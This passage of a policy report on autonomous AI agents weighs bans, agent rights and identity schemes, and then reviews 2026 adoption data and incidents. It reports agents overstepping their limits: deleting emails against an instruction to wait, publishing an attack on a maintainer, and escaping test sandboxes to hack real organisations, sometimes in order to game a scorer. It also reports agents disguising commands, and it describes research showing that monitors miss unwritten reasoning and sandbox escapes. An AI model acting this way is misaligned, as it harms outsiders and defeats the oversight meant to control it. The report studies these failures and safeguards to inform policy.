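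The comparison with drugs also leaves out the agents that a ban would prevent. Suppose that 10,000 self-sovereign agents would operate if they were legal, and 1,000 of them would commit crimes. If a ban reduced the total to 800, there would be fewer criminal agents even if all 800 were criminals, but if it reduced the total only to 2,000, there could be twice as many. Ball gives no estimate of either figure, and says he is very uncertain how many agents there will be and how much crime they will commit.

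### Whether agents with rights would have less reason to resist

A related argument concerns agents that are too weak to seize power and have goals people do not share. If the law gives such an agent no way to pursue its goals openly, its best options are to hide them or escape. If it can own property and make contracts, it can trade instead. An agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible could earn money and buy them, and committing fraud would risk its ability to keep doing so. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein explore this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their case does not require that AI can suffer, because the main benefit is safety for people.

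Critics object that any law would still forbid some profitable things. An agent allowed to own property has less reason to steal, but if it could gain more by secretly starting a pandemic, it would still have a reason to deceive people. Paying burglars not to steal would also reduce burglary, but few people would recommend it. Supporters reply that humans with conflicting goals mostly live together peacefully because crime usually doesn't benefit the criminal. But humans also care about each other and about fitting in, and an agent might not.

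Rights are most likely to help while agents are weak enough for the law to punish them. Once an agent is too powerful to punish, it could take what it wanted whether or not the law allowed it to trade, and it might have used its earlier freedom to gather money and computing power.

### An identity for every agent

Ball proposes a system of identification for agents rather than broad rights. It would let lawful agents take part in the economy and shut out the others. Each agent would have a unique, permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for someone, its identifier would lead back to that person, who would also need a unique identifier.

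Ball wants to keep anonymous speech. A social media site could confirm that an account belonged to a human without learning who that person is. But Ball thinks nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power or order synthetic DNA anonymously.

Self-sovereign agents would have identifiers of their own. If one committed a crime, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Ball considers either giving each running copy a separate identifier or tying all copies to the model they run on. In the second case, if copies of one model committed enough crimes, every self-sovereign copy of it would be blacklisted. Ball thinks this collective punishment would give AI systems that do AI research a reason to make their successors behave well.

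He would also restrict what self-sovereign agents can do in the physical world. By default, they could not buy up a street of houses or operate a bulldozer over the internet, although an agent with a human responsible for it might be allowed to.

Little of this exists. The Business Times' *AI agents, we're going to need to see some ID* reported in September 2026 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering digital passports for agents. In *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues wrote in April that agents still had no widely adopted way to prove whom they represent. They were writing for an investor in blockchain technology and recommend that technology as the solution, but Ball also says the necessary protocols are nowhere near ready.

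Blacklisting is also difficult because a blacklisted agent could copy itself and register the copy under another name. The system would have to make new identities expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the law. Qu and colleagues suggest that self-sovereign agents might have to post such a bond or carry insurance. Tying identifiers to models would also help, but someone would have to detect agents that disguise their models, and blacklisting a model would also penalize copies that had broken no law.

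Freezing an agent's money is also harder if it holds cryptocurrency, since nobody can disable a wallet on the network itself. Governments could require exchanges and cloud companies to refuse the agent's payments, but it could look for companies elsewhere that still accepted them.

### The claim that the future is already decided

Ball argues that one kind of agent is inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, think almost all important technology is inevitable. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay the water.

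Their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for rival inventors filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible.

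Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues put AI that can do whole jobs in the same category as nuclear weapons, because a country without it would soon fall far behind.

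In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that societies often leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also argues that the theory can't be disproved if its supporters decide that a technology was not important enough only after people have given it up. This is a fair criticism of the cloning example, although supporters could avoid the problem by judging each technology's expected advantages before looking at what happened to it.

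Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. The example shows that people can change which technologies become competitive. But it supports funding alternatives to autonomous agents more than it supports banning them, because the subsidies worked by creating the kind of substitute that Barnett and colleagues say makes restraint easy.

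Even if full automation is inevitable, a ban might be worthwhile if it delayed automation. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, but they oppose it because they expect automation to bring great wealth and longer lives. Their case against a ban therefore depends more on automation being good than on its being inevitable. Someone who expected automation to be disastrous could accept their whole argument for inevitability and still want a ban to delay it.

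One can also accept the prediction but dispute what follows from it. In *Human agency at stake*, LessWrong user senyakk agrees that automation will come but argues that people can still decide who owns it and who benefits.

### Where Ball and Krueger disagree

Ball and Krueger both expect rules on how AI is used to fail. Krueger concludes from this that governments must stop the development of capable AI, while Ball concludes that governments must prepare to live with agents nobody controls.

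Krueger and Ball differ partly over whether AI can be stopped. Krueger thinks governments could stop it by controlling the chip supply. Ball thinks self-sovereign agents were unavoidable given how little governments understood about AI, and that no regulation will now solve the problem. He doesn't explain why chip controls in particular would fail. His reasons are mainly political and Krueger's are mainly technical, so both could be right if governments are able to stop AI but don't.

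If today's models can already support themselves, as Ball suspects, a ban on training better ones would come too late to prevent self-sovereign agents. The ban could still keep these agents from becoming more powerful, and removing the chips would stop most of them.

Unlike Krueger, Ball thinks human extinction is unlikely, although he considers a loss of control possible. Experts are also divided. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that, without better safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control.

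Whether Ball's plan makes sense depends partly on how dangerous the agents are. An agent that needs a bank account and a rented server has a reason to protect its good standing, so the threat of blacklisting could deter it. That threat would hardly deter an agent that could take over the internet, because it would need neither. If Krueger is right about what is coming, Ball's plan would work best against the least dangerous agents.

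### Whether governments could run Ball's scheme

Ball doubts that America could build the identity system his plan needs. He thinks the effort would probably fail if the federal government led it, because the government is generally incompetent and the public is suspicious of federal identification. He would prefer a trusted private organisation to lead it, perhaps one that does not exist yet, with the government as a partner.

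An advantage of Ball's approach is that a private scheme could start small. A bank that refuses unidentified agents protects itself even if other banks do nothing, whereas Krueger's ban would achieve little until the main chip-producing countries cooperated. But a partial scheme protects only its members, and a rogue agent could keep running as long as one cloud company accepted its payments.

To keep rogue agents from running, governments would have to make nearly every provider of large-scale computing power check its customers. Governments that could do this could also enforce much of a ban on self-sovereign agents, by telling the same providers to refuse all such agents. Ball's doubts about enforcement therefore count against his own plan nearly as much as against a ban. His better argument is that lawful agents would have a reason to cooperate with the checks, leaving the authorities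 fewer agents to pursue.

### Predictions that help to come true

Some critics think talk of inevitability is part of the problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief 187* calls it a business strategy. Drago notes that Mechanize, whose essay ends with a job advertisement, is recruiting, and that engineers are more likely to help automate the economy if they believe someone else will do it anyway. A reader of *On the Loose* was outraged that people at AI companies keep describing the danger as something only others can stop. By October, Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI.

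Someone with a stake in a prediction can still be right, so a better test is whether the outcome depends on many people believing the prediction. Ball's claim about deliberate release mostly doesn't, because one person is enough to make it true. Mechanize's prediction depends more on belief, because advanced AI takes scarce researchers and a lot of money, and progress would slow if enough of them went elsewhere. Ball's dismissal of stronger controls also depends on belief, because if the United States and China each assume that an agreement is impossible, neither will try to negotiate one.

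Ball has since rejected a different prediction of inevitability. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture in October, he describes companies handing decisions to AI because human involvement slows them down, until people no longer run the world. His description resembles Krueger's "adopt or die", but Ball says he detests the idea that people must accept that outcome.

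The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, reports that Ball's remedies included limiting the power of AI systems and perhaps nationalising the industry. He still preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, because he feared that regulation would drive development underground. If the account is accurate, Ball now thinks people can restrain some AI development, which brings him closer to Krueger than *On the Loose* suggests.

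## Is the spread of autonomous agents inevitable?

Krueger and Ball both expect people to hand more and more work to agents. Other writers predicted this years before today's products existed, and the prediction can now be partly checked against figures from 2026. Programmers have adopted agents very quickly, but they usually still supervise them, and some websites and software projects have tried to shut agents out.

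### Why agents might replace tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives the most detailed argument that tool AI will lose out to agents. The essay answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who thought advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. Karnofsky expected such a system to be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. Gwern replies that agents would beat it both economically and technically.

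The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human oversight takes half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. So as the AI gets faster, a company gains more by removing the person.

Suppose a job takes 30 minutes of AI work and 30 minutes of human review. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes, and review accounts for over 90% of that. A competitor that skips review needs only three minutes but doesn't catch the agent's mistakes. The table gives the average time per job, assuming that review catches and fixes every mistake and that each mistake takes ten hours to repair if review is skipped.

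| Jobs with a mistake | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 5% | 33 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 2% | 33 minutes | 15 minutes |

Companies that supervise their agents therefore have a competitive advantage while agents are unreliable, but a disadvantage once agents are reliable enough. Even then, a company can keep some oversight. At a 2% error rate, reviewing one job in ten would raise the average time per job from 15 minutes to about 17. The table also leaves out harm to other people, which a company has less reason to count unless the law makes it pay.

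Gwern's example of people becoming a hindrance is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But chess has a clear winner, so players soon find out whether they are helping. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants might not know for years whether its staff were improving the decisions.

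The technical argument is that acting also makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it works like a tool. Gwern concludes that an agent can at least match any tool, and can beat it wherever acting helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

Acting helps partly because a system can choose its own evidence. Suppose one of 1,000 changes to a program introduced a bug. Ten tests at points fixed in advance would narrow the search to about 91 changes. An agent that chose each test after seeing the previous result could halve the number of remaining changes each time and find the faulty one within ten tests. Gwern finds similar gains throughout machine learning, where a system can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train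 on.

This is a good argument for letting AI run experiments, but not for letting it run them unsupervised in the outside world. An agent looking for a bug can do the whole search in a closed test environment, without access to a bank account. Today's language models also learn a lot from fixed collections of text, so a system that people use only as a tool can still be very capable.

A tool could also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the AI itself is one of the available resources, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. The user can refuse, but will be under pressure to accept if competitors do.

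Gwern does not claim that agents are certain to win. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption, but expects that the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

### The pressures to build agents

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which Krueger co-wrote, describes five pressures to build more agentic systems. The first is competition between businesses. Militaries may also fear that an enemy's systems will act faster than forces that wait for human decisions. Researchers, companies and countries want the prestige of building the most advanced systems. Few regulations prevented this in 2023. The fifth pressure is that agency can emerge in models that nobody designed as agents. For example, language models trained to predict text reasoned much better over several steps when users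 told them to think step by step.

The economic pressure is the easiest to observe. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, states that companies are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. There is now more regulation than when Chan and colleagues saw no clear prospect of rules for agentic systems in the near future. California and the European Union have since imposed duties on developers of powerful models, but these laws mostly set conditions and leave companies free to build agents.

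The paper also considers the objection that predictions of this kind are a form of technological determinism, which excuses developers and removes the reason to regulate them. It answers that someone can consistently campaign to ban certain agents while working to reduce the harm from any that appear anyway, because the five pressures make agents more likely without making them certain. Chan and colleagues were more pessimistic about whether failures would discourage companies. They expected hype and heavy investment to push unreliable systems into use.

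### How much control people have handed over

Agents have spread fastest in software. By early 2026, coding agents were used in close to 30% of projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and in 76% of new projects, according to estimates cited by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The GitHub figures count projects, so they do not show how much of the work agents did.

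Anthropic's report also shows how users and the model divided the work in about 400,000 sessions, run by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. The model made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction set off around ten actions, and occasionally more than 100. Most of these users were therefore still directing the agent, though few were checking how it did each part of the job.

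The report probably understates autonomy because it leaves out agents that run without a person in the session, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, gives some idea of how such agents operate. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

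These figures are rough, because the model that classified the actions had no information about whether a person reviewed the work later. The sample also covers only one company's customers. Still, if about 27% of actions had no human involvement, a sizeable minority of agent activity was already unsupervised in early 2026.

People were also less involved in complex work, with some form of human involvement in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, such as editing a line of code. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is the bottleneck Gwern described. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

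But the trend was not uniform. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over several months. The longest turns had nearly doubled in length by early January, but then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the number of users doubled, which brought in people with different kinds of work. Autonomy can therefore rise among experienced users without showing up in an average across all users.

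Some developers are replacing human approval with automatic checks. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because they stop paying attention. He noted that the automatic mode he was discussing would still not have stopped the action in 11% of cases. If he is right, even companies that take safety seriously may stop requiring human approval.

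### Software projects that forbid autonomous agents

Agents can write code much faster than volunteers can review it, and open-source maintainers have complained of a flood of plausible but worthless contributions. Many have responded with written rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

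Only 42 of the policies (14.9%) forbid AI-written code, while 83.3% permit or encourage it. Hora and colleagues found 26 cases in which a policy disallowed autonomous agents, at most about 9% of the policies. The projects behind the Bitcoin software and the Zed code editor both disallow such agents. Several of these policies name OpenClaw specifically, an agent that can run in a loop without supervision.

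The policies restrict autonomy more than that 9% suggests. About two-thirds of them require a high level of human involvement, which usually means the contributor must understand, test or be able to explain the code. An agent that submitted work unattended would break those rules too. Only three policies accept a low level of involvement.

It is much less clear that people obey these policies. Hora and colleagues studied what the policies contain and did not measure compliance. The llama.cpp project has a notice telling any fully autonomous agent to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets. Vitest labels contributions that look automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. These rules can catch a careless operator but are weaker against someone who submits an agent's work under their own name and answers questions about it, although that person is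 then at least somewhat involved.

At least one project, NetBox, which makes software for documenting computer networks, has replaced its ban on AI-generated contributions with guidance for coding agents. Another project moved in the opposite direction and explicitly forbade agents from interacting with its code. An earlier study by the same group found that 78% of 118 policies were permissive, compared with 83.3% in the larger sample. Because the two samples differ, this is only weak evidence that projects are becoming more tolerant, but it gives no sign of a general move towards bans.

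### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

Amazon has gone further than most companies to exclude outside agents. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024, at Amazon's request, to pause shopping by agents, but later restarted it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. If that account is right, Perplexity evaded the restriction until Amazon sued.

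The courts have not made the spread of agents inevitable. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit's August ruling in Perplexity's favour depended on how the company's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges said that the result might differ if an agent's maker had more control or used its own servers to contact the website directly.

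On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out. Judge Milan Smith had written in the August opinion that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

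Amazon had more immediate success with a technical block. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026 and declined Amazon's request to keep it off the store. On the night of 20 September, people using Muse to shop on Amazon began to see pop-ups with the message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's terms.

Websites usually turn software away by listing unwanted programs in a file called robots.txt and relying on them to comply. Amazon's file bars 99 named programs from its entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Muse has no published name to put in the file, and its browsing looks like the customer's own, but Amazon recognised it anyway. A website can therefore block an agent that does not identify itself, at least for a while, though a small shop may find this harder than Amazon.

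Amazon makes shopping agents too, so its blocks affect whose agents people use more than whether they use agents at all. It may eventually let in some outside agents. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was talking to agent makers about an arrangement that worked for everyone. At the time, consumers were mostly using agents to research products and still making the purchases themselves.

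### Why adoption might be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason to doubt that agents will soon run everything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology can improve quickly while its effects spread slowly, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think businesses will have good reasons to keep control of AI, because poorly controlled systems are too unreliable to be worth using.

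The data from 2026 fit this view fairly well outside software. In Anthropic's February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software is an unusually easy place to start because the work is already digital, and programmers can test a change and undo it if it fails.

Users also need to understand the task, and a company cannot replace that knowledge just by buying an agent. In the sessions that Anthropic studied up to April, people rated as novices at a task reached a clearly verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

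Coding skill seems to matter less. People in other occupations reached verified success in 26% of sessions, only slightly behind the 30% for people in software jobs. Writing and data analysis rose from about 10% of sessions to 20% over the seven months, and use grew fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers. Agents have therefore begun to spread beyond programming, and the software figures suggest that this spread could be much faster than that of electricity.

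Anthropic's view that models could handle more autonomy than people give them also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means that adoption lags behind capability. It also means that autonomy could rise quickly without further progress in AI, if people came to trust agents more or a competitor forced them to delegate more. Slow adoption gives governments time to act, but they should not count on having decades.

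### Which agents are likely to spread

The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that agents will spread everywhere no matter what anyone does. Amazon has kept a rival's agent out of its store, at least temporarily, and most open-source projects with AI policies require human involvement. Adoption also depends on what courts and platforms allow.

It is reasonable to predict that coding agents will keep spreading unless governments intervene. They are already common, their users rely on them for many hours a week, and rules against AI-written code are rare. A ban would take away a product that people already use and want. The prediction is less certain for shopping agents and others that need access to someone else's website, because their spread depends on consumers' trust and on the outcome of disputes such as Amazon's. It is less certain still for unsupervised agents in dangerous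 work, where the harm from a mistake can far outweigh the expense of human review. Gwern's argument implies that companies will drop the review once agents are reliable enough, but it includes no estimate of when that will be.

Krueger claims that people will turn capable AI into autonomous agents even if the law forbids it. The evidence is strongest for agents that people can assemble from open-weight models and free software. Some people already run such agents without supervision, often enough that software projects have had to write rules against them.

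However, nearly all the restrictions tried so far are private rules, and the usual penalty is a rejected contribution or a blocked account. People's evasion of those rules is weak evidence of how they would respond to a law backed by fines or prison. Agents that need the most powerful models are also easier to restrict while a few companies control access to those models. For those agents, the evidence shows strong commercial pressure, but not yet that a law on use would fail.

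Krueger's gradual disempowerment would require organisations to give up control, and most have not yet done so. People are handing over execution much faster than planning. Claude Code's users still made 70% of planning decisions themselves, and a fall in that share would be the best evidence for Krueger's view.

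## What agent failures show about the danger and the safeguards

How agents behave when something goes wrong matters more as people hand them more work. The best evidence comes from a handful of incidents in 2026 described by the people or organisations involved. The milder incidents happened in ordinary use, and the most serious happened in tests where developers or evaluators had left out safeguards that customers' versions normally have.

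### Two failures in ordinary use

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out the AI agent OpenClaw on her email in February 2026. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so she connected it to her main one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails, although the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete emails. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

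The likely cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was the size of the main inbox. Its text filled the model's prompt, so the software compressed it to make room and apparently dropped the instruction to wait. Yue had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but did not know whether she had missed one. Either way, the only safeguard for her emails was a sentence in a prompt. If her email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, the emails would have been safe whatever happened to the prompt.

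Another OpenClaw agent attacked someone's reputation in the same month. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that it submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The harm grew when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations Shambaugh never said. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the site later admitted AI had fabricated them. That was a separate failure by journalists using an AI tool.

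The agent's operator came forward anonymously, according to a Longterm Wiki copy of Shambaugh's later post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. It is unclear how far the operator's instructions encouraged the attack, because outsiders have to rely on the operator's own account.

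The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's own data but did nothing to protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and monitoring by a model's developer would have worked poorly. A rule that made operators identifiable would have given Shambaugh someone to contact.

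### Three sets of tests that reached real targets

In tests of hacking ability, an agent usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, without internet access or any approved way to communicate with each other. But they could use an internal service for installing software, and they found ways to leave messages on it and reach the internet through it.

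METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, investigated the agents' behavior from inside OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

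Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out the flags without doing the hacking, but wrote that the automatic scorer would check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. The scorer did not check how the agents found the flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

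The agents obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also took control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents were using it to reach the internet again. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

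The outside investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI to read over a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

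OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each, the prompt stated that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its reasoning recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
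- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, before the library's own security removed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched far more widely and found no other incidents as serious.

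Anthropic has changed its view of what caused the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had called their targets simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

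The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

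The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July and continued until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Some prompts contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI was unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. When AISI later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

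### Missing safeguards and failed ones

In the tests, people told the agents to hack something but did not tell them to attack outsiders. The table separates the precautions that nobody had taken from those that were in place but failed.

| Incident | Setting | Missing safeguards | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email | Ordinary use | A permission that excluded deletion | The instruction to wait, and commands from her phone |
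| Attack on Shambaugh | Ordinary use | Approval before publishing, and an identifiable operator | None known |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Company test | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and customer safeguards | The sandbox, and the response to early signs |
| Anthropic's incidents | Company tests | Real-time monitoring, customer safeguards, and limits on permitted targets | Isolation from the internet, and the models' safety training |
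| AISI's test | Government test | Monitoring designed for the test, developers' hacking filters, and limits on internet use | The models' safety training |

Both companies later checked whether the missing safeguards would have worked. OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions in its customer version can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also estimated that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor for reviewing past runs.

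Anthropic's results were less uniform. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents the company first disclosed, and the automatic checks in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

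### Whether monitoring can keep up

A monitor is often a second AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged that oversight largely worked but depended on properties of AI systems that might not last. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of those properties were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

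One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The more a model can work out without writing, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

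In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

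These findings mostly weaken conditions that depend on understanding what an agent is doing. A spending limit or a sandbox with no internet connection works whether or not anyone can read the agent's reasoning, but OpenAI's agents show that a sandbox can have flaws nobody knows about.

Outsiders also have difficulty finding out which safeguards a product has. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, developers had published an agent-specific safety document for only 4 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. For 25 products, developers disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 they gave no information about third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer or regulator could not tell.

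AISI's leaders gave a similar warning about the most advanced systems in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. They had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful models, according to Inc. Russia. They added that developers set their own limits on acceptable danger, and outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to them.

### Early warnings or poor precautions

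Supporters of a ban see the incidents as early signs of a danger that grows as agents become more capable. Sanders and Casar cite recent escapes in support of their bill. OpenAI, which does not want a ban, also called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning people get.

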